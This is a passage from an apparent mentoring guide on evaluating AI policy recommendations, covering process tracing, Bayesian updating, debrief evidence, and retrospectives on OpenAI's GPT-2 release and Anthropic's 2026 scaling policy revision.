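Political scientists use process tracing to explain single cases. They list the steps by which a suspected cause would have led to the outcome, work out what evidence each step should have left, and look for it. They then do the same for rival explanations. Some evidence can rule out a claim but cannot confirm it. If the chair's lawyers finished the clause before the memo arrived, the memo did not shape it, but showing that the memo arrived first proves little because many other documents did too. Other evidence can nearly confirm the claim, such as an email in which an aide pastes a paragraph from the memo and asks the lawyers to turn it into a clause. Failing to find such an email means little, since staff often just talk to each other.

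Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, assumes that a result had several causes. An evaluator sets out the chain from the work to the result, with the assumptions behind each link, and gathers evidence on both the links and the other causes. The evaluator then writes a provisional account, shows it to people who might dispute it, and collects more evidence where the account is weakest. The evaluator normally concludes that the work did or did not make a real contribution, without estimating how large it was.

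An aide might have read the incident-reporting memo and told the chair about near misses, after which the chair asked for a clause and the lawyers wrote one. The clause could also have come from news of the break-in at Hugging Face, or from GovAI's brief, which had already made the same recommendation. The broader idea of reporting AI incidents is older, and Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had proposed a government system for collecting the reports.

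The mentee can put rough numbers on this. Suppose the chair introduces a bill with a near-miss clause in February 2027. Given the rivals, the mentee starts with a 20% chance that the memo shaped the clause, meaning that without the memo the clause would have been missing or substantially different. The mentee then notices that the clause covers any model that "escapes its developer's control, whether or not anyone is hurt", which is almost exactly the memo's phrase. The mentee judges this ten times likelier if the memo shaped the clause than if it did not, say 50% against 5%. By Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by ten:

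$$\frac{0.20}{0.80}\times 10 = 2.5, \qquad \frac{2.5}{1+2.5}\approx 71\%.$$

Next, an official reports that the idea was already circulating in the committee before the memo arrived. The mentee could hear this even if the memo did shape the clause, but judges it half as likely in that case, say 40% against 80%:

$$2.5\times 0.5 = 1.25, \qquad \frac{1.25}{1+1.25}\approx 56\%.$$

This multiplication works only if the official's report does not affect how distinctive the wording is. Suppose the official adds that another group's letter had used much the same phrase. The match is now perhaps only twice as likely if the memo shaped the clause, and the two pieces of evidence cancel out. The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate:

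| Starting estimate | After the wording | After the official's report | If another group had used the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 21% | 5% |
| 20% | 71% | 56% | 20% |
| 40% | 87% | 77% | 40% |

The mentee should write down the starting estimate and the memo's distinctive phrases before the bill comes out, because afterwards any phrase the two documents share will look like evidence of influence. The memo contains "reasonable grounds to suspect", for example, but lawyers use that phrase everywhere, so finding it in the bill would not be evidence that the drafters used the memo. Keeping a list of who received the memo and when also helps.

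### Judging the advocates instead of the campaign

Some experienced observers think such investigations rarely succeed. In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argue that the standard tools of evaluation are almost useless for policy advocacy. A food bank can count the people it feeds each day, but advocates may see nothing happen for decades and then win or lose within a month.

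Teles and Schmitt's main example is a pair of American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. The two used similar strategies, spending years building coalitions and courting business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Copying successful campaigns doesn't work reliably, because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls used to be effective, but it became nearly useless when everyone did it. Interim goals can also mislead, since a small early law may persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem.

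Teles and Schmitt conclude that funders should spread their money over many bets, judge them together over as long a period as possible, and evaluate the advocates more than any particular campaign. Evaluators should look for what they call strategic capacity, the ability to notice political changes early, understand the opposition and adapt. They can assess it by reading an organisation's work, staying close to the politics, and learning whom others in the field trust. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, a later interview with both men, Teles compares advocacy to spinning a revolver with 20,000 chambers every day, where having a bullet ready matters but the result depends mostly on chance. He adds that people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

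One objection is that this method rewards reputation. Insiders trust organisations they already know, partly through past victories that, on Teles and Schmitt's own account, may have been luck. A newcomer with a better argument has no such record. Teles and Schmitt admit part of the problem, warning that competitors judge each other too harshly, friends judge too generously, and all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance. They still think that people in a policy network generally form reasonably accurate views of one another, but they offer no test of this. Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, admires the paper but notes that it has little data and few citations. Evaluators' own judgement is also hard to check, because they get the same slow and ambiguous feedback as the advocates they assess.

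One response is to give the evaluator's judgement more structure. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* provides a framework of nine conditions for a campaign, including effective champions and favourable timing, to be used alongside expert judgement. This should help two evaluators see where they disagree. But the framework, like strategic capacity, is about an organisation's ability to win, and the laws it gets passed may still be bad.

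What happens to a single memo depends mostly on chance, but over three months a mentor can see whether the mentee notices that a committee has lost interest in a topic, or rewrites a clause after hearing that an agency has no staff.

### How AI governance organisations judge their own influence

Published assessments by AI governance organisations and their funders are mostly lists of activities and successes. The *2025 Year in Review* (2025) from IAPS, an American think tank, is fairly typical. IAPS credits its research with contributing to two bills, one on the security of AI chips and one on rewarding people who report chip smuggling. It also says that the American government's AI Action Plan reflected some of its recommendations. These claims are specific enough for an outsider to investigate, but IAPS does not explain how it ruled out other sources for the same ideas. It also reports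 more than 40 media features and ends the review by asking readers for donations.

GovAI is more cautious in its claims. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the events it held, the advice it gave and the posts its staff filled, including a vice-chair's role in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists an advisory role on that code and testimony to the European Parliament. Such posts give people a chance to influence a text, but listing them doesn't show which sentences would have been different without those people.

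Some organisations give percentages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that 92% of the recommendations from its ransomware task force had seen "some or significant progress". This figure counts progress whether or not the task force caused it, and "some" progress is a generous standard. If only fully accepted recommendations counted, Britain's Climate Change Committee would score about 0.5%.

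An assessment's findings can also depend on its date. The European AI & Society Fund (2023), which funds charities that work on AI policy, based its *Impact report* on reflections that its grantees wrote in April 2023, shortly before the European Parliament voted on its position on the AI Act. The report came out after the vote, so the fund could credit its grantees with "tangible victories" on subjects such as biometric identification and predictive policing. But Parliament's position was not yet law. In the later *How ready are social and tech justice organisations*, the fund still claims significant victories but concedes that the final Act falls short in many respects, for instance by letting companies determine their own degree of risk.

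The most explicit method comes from a very small organisation. In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), weeatquince, who had helped run a group in the British Parliament that promotes long-term thinking, gives each policy change three ratings:

- **Impact** is low, medium or high, according to how far the change advanced the organisation's own goals.
- **Attribution** is the organisation's share of all the outside work that drove the change, so the shares of all the organisations add up to 100%.
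- **Counterfactual** is the chance that the change would not have happened without the organisation. If a change needed two groups, each can claim 100%.

The mentee's 56% is a counterfactual rating in this sense. For a new House of Lords committee on risk and a government promise to review how it assesses risks, weeatquince puts attribution at 50% and the counterfactual at 67%. For the Scottish government's plans for a Future Generations Commissioner, the counterfactual stayed at 95%, but attribution fell to 45% from 95% in the earlier report, because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021. Attribution can therefore change with the date of the estimate even when the original work has not, so each figure needs a date.

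These are one insider's estimates, and the review does not give the evidence behind each percentage. They are still more useful than a list of meetings, because someone who disagrees can say which number is wrong and why. weeatquince complains that many organisations present meetings and newspaper mentions as impact. The review also states that its impact rating does not judge whether the organisation's goals were good, so even a perfect score would leave the question of soundness open.

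### Jobs, grants and praise

Mentees are often persuaded most by personal signals, such as being selected for a fellowship. In 2025 GovAI had 18,000 applications and hosted 81 seasonal fellows, and IAPS chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants. Someone chosen over roughly 200 others may well assume that their policy views are good, but the selectors chose them before they had written the memo, so they could not have judged it.

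A later job offer is not much better evidence. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Few recommendations have shown results by then, so employers must be hiring mainly on other grounds, such as clear writing and a good reference. If the mentor liked the memo and wrote the reference, the job offer partly reflects the same opinion. Alumni's own estimates are weak evidence too. In a survey for GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. Respondents can't observe the career they would otherwise have had, and the impact they were estimating hadn't happened yet.

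Funding depends on a donor's priorities and budget as well as on how promising the donor finds the work. Around the start of 2021, weeatquince's group failed to raise money to expand, but two of the three British policy changes that it counts as successes came within the next few months. A donor who judged the group by its fundraising would have missed these successes, and even knowing about them would not have shown whether the policies were wise.

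Praise can also come from fewer independent sources than it seems to. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, a career guide, lists GovAI among the organisations whose research it thinks especially likely to help. The guide discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds GovAI. The recommendation may be deserved, but a mentee should not count the grant and the recommendation as independent endorsements. The guide also warns that the value of policy research is hard to judge, but it illustrates the success of the think tank CSET with testimony to Congress, press citations and its founding director's job advising the president.

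Praise from allies is weak evidence because they would probably have praised a bad memo too. Suppose people who already want near-miss reporting would praise a sound memo 95% of the time and an unsound one 85% of the time. Their praise should raise a 50% belief that the memo is sound to only about 53%. If an opponent would concede the main argument 20% of the time when it is sound and 5% of the time when it isn't, that concession should raise the 50% belief to 80%.

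The best time for a mentor to explain this is when the good news arrives, because the mentee is about to draw the wrong lesson from it. The mentor can congratulate the mentee and say, "They hired you because you write clearly and work hard. We still don't know whether companies will investigate less under your bill." It also helps to ask which entry in the decision record the news affects. A job offer usually affects none of them. The chair's decision to introduce the bill resolves one forecast about adoption but leaves the forecasts about effects unresolved.

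The mentor and mentee should have the same conversation after a rejection. If the chair drops the bill because the party has promised not to spend money this year, the mentor can point out that the mentee has learned something about timing and budgets but has no new reason to think near misses should go unreported.

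## Retrospectives on past recommendations

A retrospective is a structured review of a forecast or recommendation long after it was made. For the incident-reporting memo, it might take place in January 2031, when the last forecast in the decision record will have resolved. The mentee will know much more by then, but hindsight bias and outcome bias distort people's judgement as soon as they learn how things turned out, so reviewers should grade the reasoning before anyone looks at the result.

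### How to run a retrospective

In December 2026, the mentee chooses two review dates and writes them in the decision record. The first is in January 2029, after the forecast about the governor's signature resolves, and the second is in January 2031. Without fixed dates, people tend to hold reviews only after a scandal or a triumph. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) why it was withholding its language model GPT-2, and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It published a follow-up that August.

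On the day of the retrospective, the mentee writes down from memory what the memo recommended, why, and how likely each forecast event seemed, and only then opens the record. If the governor signed the bill and the mentee remembers giving this a 45% chance, but the recorded forecast was 30%, hindsight probably added the 15 points.

A grader who doesn't know the outcome then evaluates the reasoning. The grader gets the memo and the decision record, with nothing dated after December 2026, and scores them with the fellowship's six-question rubric. The grader also guesses whether the governor signed the bill. A confident, correct guess suggests that the grader may already have known. A colleague in another country probably won't know what happened to one state's bill, but by 2031 everybody will know how AI has developed since 2026, and nobody can ignore that completely.

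Grades are easier to collect early. Hindsight can't affect the mentors' scores from the fellowship, so the mentee should keep them with the record. But those mentors shared the assumptions of 2026. If only the later grader notices a flaw, either nobody could have seen it at the time or the whole field overlooked it. To find out which, the mentee can look for older documents that mention the flaw.

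Only then does the mentee establish what happened, starting with the resolution criteria. Suppose the governor signed the bill in 2028, but by the end of 2030 government bodies had published findings on only one near miss, not three. The mentee lists rival explanations and the evidence each should have left, as in process tracing:

- **There were few near misses.** Journalists and security companies would have found few as well.
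- **Developers did not report them.** Lawsuits or leaks would reveal incidents that are missing from the state's count.
- **The agency could not analyse the reports.** Its budget would show too few staff.
- **The agency shared its findings privately.** People at the AI companies would have received them.

Suppose the agency received 14 reports and had one analyst, who was also responsible for work on earthquakes. The mentor had warned in 2026 that the agency had nobody to analyse the reports, and the mentee had responded by adding a sentence about budgets.

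Last, the mentee writes down one change of practice, such as "before recommending that an agency collect something, call the agency and ask who would read it". One change is easier to keep up than ten, and when the mentee writes the next memo, they can check whether they made the call. A resolution like "think harder about implementation" is too vague to check. The change should also take little effort, because one case is weak evidence and the lesson may be wrong.

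Successes need the same review as failures. If a major accident had led Congress to investigate and publish three findings, the mentee's forecast would have come true even if the state law had done nothing. Reviewing only failures also leaves nothing to compare them with. Suppose a fellowship finds that eight of ten failed memos relied on a single official's account of what a committee wanted. If 24 of 30 successful memos did the same, the practice was equally common in both groups and doesn't explain the failures.

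### How well after-action reviews work

The best evidence on reviews of this kind comes from after-action reviews, or debriefs, in which people discuss what they have just done and what to do differently. The American military adopted them decades ago, and hospitals and airlines now use them too. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide from the American health agency AHRQ, advises leaders to ask what went well and what the team could improve, avoid blaming individuals, and finish by setting goals.

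Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance*, combined 46 samples with 2,136 people and found that those who held debriefs outperformed those who did not by an average of 0.67 of a standard deviation. Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018), in *Debriefs*, describe the benefit of well-conducted debriefs as a 25% improvement in team effectiveness. If performance follows a bell curve, a gain of 0.67 of a standard deviation moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. That is a gain of about 25 percentile points, not a 25% reduction in mistakes.

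A larger meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur in 2021 covered 61 studies and found an average gain of 0.79. The two results are reassuringly close, though they probably draw on many of the same studies and so are not fully independent.

Ellis and Davidi tested in 2005 whether it helps to review successes. Soldiers did a series of navigation exercises, and after each day of training one group discussed only its failures while another also discussed its successes. The second group improved more. At the start, both groups had richer explanations for their failures than for their successes, which suggests that people don't examine success closely unless somebody asks them to.

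These results apply only partly to policy advice. A soldier learns the same day whether he reached the right hill, and the next day's exercise is similar. Most of the other studies also come from settings where people soon repeat a similar task, such as military training, simulators and medical teams. The mentee waits four years for one ambiguous result, and the next memo may be on a different subject, such as chip exports.

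A review also can't correct misleading feedback. If the New York physician who spread typhoid with his hands had held a debrief after every ward round, he would still have concluded that his diagnostic method worked.

The evidence applies best when a mentee's work resembles the tasks in the studies. After a meeting with committee staff or a practice hearing, the mentee knows within hours which answers went badly and will probably face similar questions soon. There is good evidence for a twenty-minute debrief after each. Holding a retrospective years later is a reasonable extension, but these studies did not test it.

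### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse and spam. It said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It released larger versions in May and August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

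Like a good decision record, the February post lists specific misuses, expresses uncertainty and sets a time for a review. But it gives no probabilities or dates for the misuses and doesn't specify what would show that the decision was wrong.

OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how the company looked for misuse. Its staff monitored online communities with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and it had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that they could not easily observe governments and sophisticated criminals, the groups most able to misuse the model.

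Another problem is that the public did not have the full model until November, so the lack of misuse before then is mainly evidence about the smaller versions. The years after the full release are a better test. *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), a retrospective by someone who worked on the release, concludes that everything on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. Clark also thinks the effects have been less serious than he expected. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use, which was mass-producing low-grade text to make money.

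Three lessons that people have drawn from this history conflict:

- **Clark** thinks OpenAI identified the right misuses but had no good way to predict when they would come or how bad they would be. He is now wary of using such forecasts to justify strict rules, and prefers a few policies that would be good in any future.
- **OpenAI** describes its approach to GPT-2 as one of "outsized caution" in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. It attributes this to an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in a sudden jump. It now expects gradual progress, and argues that releasing models and learning from their use makes later ones safer.
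- **Miles Brundage**, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped to plan the release. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports his reply that OpenAI released GPT-2 step by step and shared lessons each time, just as it now recommends. He worries that the company is setting a standard under which people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they may slow a release.

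The lack of early misuse fits all three. It could mean that the danger was never real, or that a real danger did not materialise this time. A calculation with invented numbers shows how little it settles. Suppose the mentee thinks it equally likely that the full GPT-2 was risky, with a 20% chance of serious misuse in its first year, or nearly harmless, with a 1% chance. If a year passes with no serious misuse, the probability that the model was risky becomes

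$$\frac{0.5\times 0.80}{0.5\times 0.80+0.5\times 0.99}\approx 45\%.$$

The probability that the risk was 20% has fallen by only five points. If monitoring would catch only half of any serious misuse, a year with no detected misuse lowers it only to 47%. Even knowing for certain that the risk had been 20% would not settle the argument between OpenAI and Brundage, because they disagree about how much evidence of danger should justify a delay.

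People also disagree about how other developers reacted. Clark thinks the slow release provoked researchers into building similar models to prove OpenAI wrong, and his examples include Salesforce's CTRL and a model called GROVER. Solaiman and colleagues had cited GROVER as a sign that other laboratories were adopting OpenAI's caution, because its developers also released it in steps, and had noted that Salesforce published an analysis of social implications alongside CTRL. Clark co-authored that report, so within five years he was using the same two models to support nearly the opposite conclusion. Deciding between these readings would require asking GROVER's developers when they started and why. One group that copied GPT-2 lends Clark's reading some support, because it published its version partly to show that copying the model was feasible. But another person who had copied GPT-2 decided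 not to publish after talking to other researchers.

The 2019 documents can settle part of the dispute about OpenAI's motives. The February post gives the risk of deceptive, biased and abusive text as the reason for the decision, and does not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. Solaiman and colleagues describe using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is close to what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. This evidence supports Brundage's account, although staff may have had other reasons they did not publish.

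The documents differ slightly from Brundage's account. In February, OpenAI promised a discussion, but not the release of any larger version. It introduced the term "staged release" in its May update, and by November Solaiman and colleagues were describing February as the first stage. Brundage was an author of all these texts and may now remember the plan as more complete than it was.

A short delay was probably a sound decision, given what OpenAI knew. Outside researchers went nine months without the full model, which was a fairly small harm if the chance of serious misuse was even a few per cent. The forecasts behind the delay were weaker. Clark admits that OpenAI did not do enough experiments to justify including each misuse on its list. It did study how synthetic news articles compared with real ones, but it had no similar study for impersonation.

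### Responsible scaling policies

In a responsible scaling policy, a company commits to having stated safeguards in place before it continues development if one of its AI models reaches a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

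On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. The company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and turned some of its old requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections and promised to publish regular Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding safety goals.

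Holden Karnofsky, whose years at GiveWell appear earlier, helped to develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the policy as his main job, and led the work on version 3.0. So he is grading a recommendation that he made, as an employee of the company that adopted it, to explain a revision that he had pushed for. He is open about this and takes significant responsibility for the change. These are the goals he says he had in 2023, and his verdicts:

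| Goal in 2023 | Karnofsky's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make AI companies work urgently on safeguards | Mixed. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The effect on security was mixed, and the requirements for more capable models were so far out of reach that they created bad incentives. |
| Test practices that governments could later require | Partial success. New laws require companies to have such policies, but no law demands ambitious safeguards or a pause. |
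| Build agreement about the risks and how to reduce them | Some success. Companies acknowledge more risk as their models improve, and Anthropic publishes more about it. |

He adds that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

Anthropic (2026) also graded its own policy, and agrees that it led to stronger safeguards but is more negative about the third goal. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it a clear moment to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Karnofsky's goal was broader than Anthropic's, so he could record some success where the company recorded mostly failure. A mentee should therefore copy the original wording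 of a goal into the retrospective before grading it.

Both verdicts also depend on causal claims. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But governments were pressing for such policies at the time, and Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023. OpenAI says its own framework helped inspire the safety commitments that 16 companies signed at a later summit. Emails and drafts from 2023 could show who was responding to whom.

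The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic broke a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, earlier telling a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. People had decided whether to support or work for Anthropic partly on this understanding, and the company benefited from it.

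The old texts partly support both sides. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. They also describe an escape clause that, in the first version, applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. METR's original proposal had suggested such an exception, which makes it more believable that Karnofsky did not expect a company to pause alone. But his goals are weak evidence of what Anthropic promised, and an exception for emergencies is much narrower than a general freedom to continue.

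Some critics think Anthropic both broke a promise and improved its policy. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wants people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Williams and Freund were negative at first and became more positive after studying the details. They still point out that Anthropic will mostly set its own goals and judge its own progress.

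Some future evidence could separate the more favourable reading of version 3.0 from the less favourable one:

| What to watch | If the new policy works as Karnofsky hopes | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Anthropic publishes conclusions that hurt its business | The reports find a reason to proceed whatever the tests show |
| The Roadmap | Anthropic meets most goals, and replaces others with better ones | Anthropic weakens goals when they become expensive |
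| Other companies | They publish good reports and roadmaps of their own | They drop their promises to pause and add nothing |

The first row tests Karnofsky's claim that the old policy created enormous pressure to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding otherwise could have forced Anthropic to stop. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but if he is right about the pressure, its assessments should now become franker. A report that justifies going ahead is weak evidence for or against this, since the risk may really be low.

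The third row needs a baseline. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had changed its framework so that it could consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. That was ten months before version 3.0, so a mentee can't assume that a company that weakens its policy after February 2026 is copying Anthropic.

Mowshowitz has also committed to saying publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. This is useful, but without a deadline, no event can show that he was right. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would one day force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, which was trading near 0% after the change. That counts against the prediction, but not necessarily against the old policy, which may have improved safeguards without ever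 causing a pause.

The hardest question is whether the 2023 recommendation was sound when Karnofsky made it. He recalls that prominent scientists had just begun to warn about catastrophic risks, and that a summit and an American executive order soon followed, so extrapolating from that year would have suggested far more regulation by 2026 than came. Some critics reply that they had predicted that competition would erode voluntary commitments. They deserve credit if they wrote it down at the time, but a fair assessment would also count their failed predictions. Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, a design weakness that was easier to foresee. A reviewer in 2023 could have asked what the company would do if it reached one of those levels before anybody knew how to meet the requirements.

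### Grading someone else's recommendation

A mentee whose own advice has no results yet can practise on cases like these. The mentor provides only the original document, such as OpenAI's February 2019 post, and the mentee grades it with the rubric before reading the later accounts. The mentee will already know about ChatGPT, so they can't grade that post blind. An obscure recommendation from a state agency would be better for blind grading.

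In famous cases, a simple way for the mentee to check whether a flaw is visible only in hindsight is to look for someone who pointed it out before the outcome was clear. Criticisms of OpenAI's decision pass this check easily. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written one day after the announcement, said that most academic specialists had reacted negatively and that some thought the model was nothing special. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that August that some researchers had called the February decision a smart precaution, while others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

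One of Clark's lessons is that nobody can control a technology when its cost falls so fast. By his estimates, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. OpenAI had partly anticipated this, since it conceded in its February post that others could reproduce the model and claimed only to be buying time. Another lesson is that misuse spreads once tools become easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues raised this possibility in November 2019, but OpenAI had not mentioned it in the February post, so the company arguably learned this during the release.

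*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, an earlier post by Mowshowitz, argues that the fears about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. It also quotes a different wording of OpenAI's 2025 account, in which the company called its caution "disproportionate" rather than "outsized". Companies can revise their web pages, so a mentee should save a copy of any document they plan to grade.

To deal with self-interest, the mentee can write down what each author stands to gain before reading the argument. OpenAI makes money by releasing models, and it concluded in its 2025 account that releasing them is good for safety. Brundage was defending a decision he had helped make. Clark is more believable because he criticises his own past work, but by 2024 he worked at Anthropic, and some of the rules he had come to oppose, such as licences for AI developers, would have applied to his employer. Critics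 have interests too, since a broken promise by Anthropic confirms what some of them had said for years. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong, but they help the mentee decide which claims to check against other documents, and they give extra weight to admissions that hurt the author's side, like Karnofsky's about the pressure to find models safe. An outsider's account is also useful. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis, devotes a chapter to the GPT-2 release and examines how weakly existing scientific customs support new rules about sharing research.

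Some recommendations hold up in retrospect because they were too vague to be proven wrong. In 2019 OpenAI advised that governments "should consider expanding or commencing initiatives" to monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society. Clark is still confident in this advice, and it may well be good, but it names no government, agency or deadline, and an official could follow it by holding one meeting. It would score zero for usability on the fellowship's rubric. A mentee who compares it with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 should notice that the decision drew far more criticism, partly because it committed OpenAI to something specific.

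The mentee will be as attached to the near-miss memo as Brundage is to the staged release. So two former fellows can exchange their memos and decision records in January 2031 and grade each other's reasoning before learning how the advice turned out.
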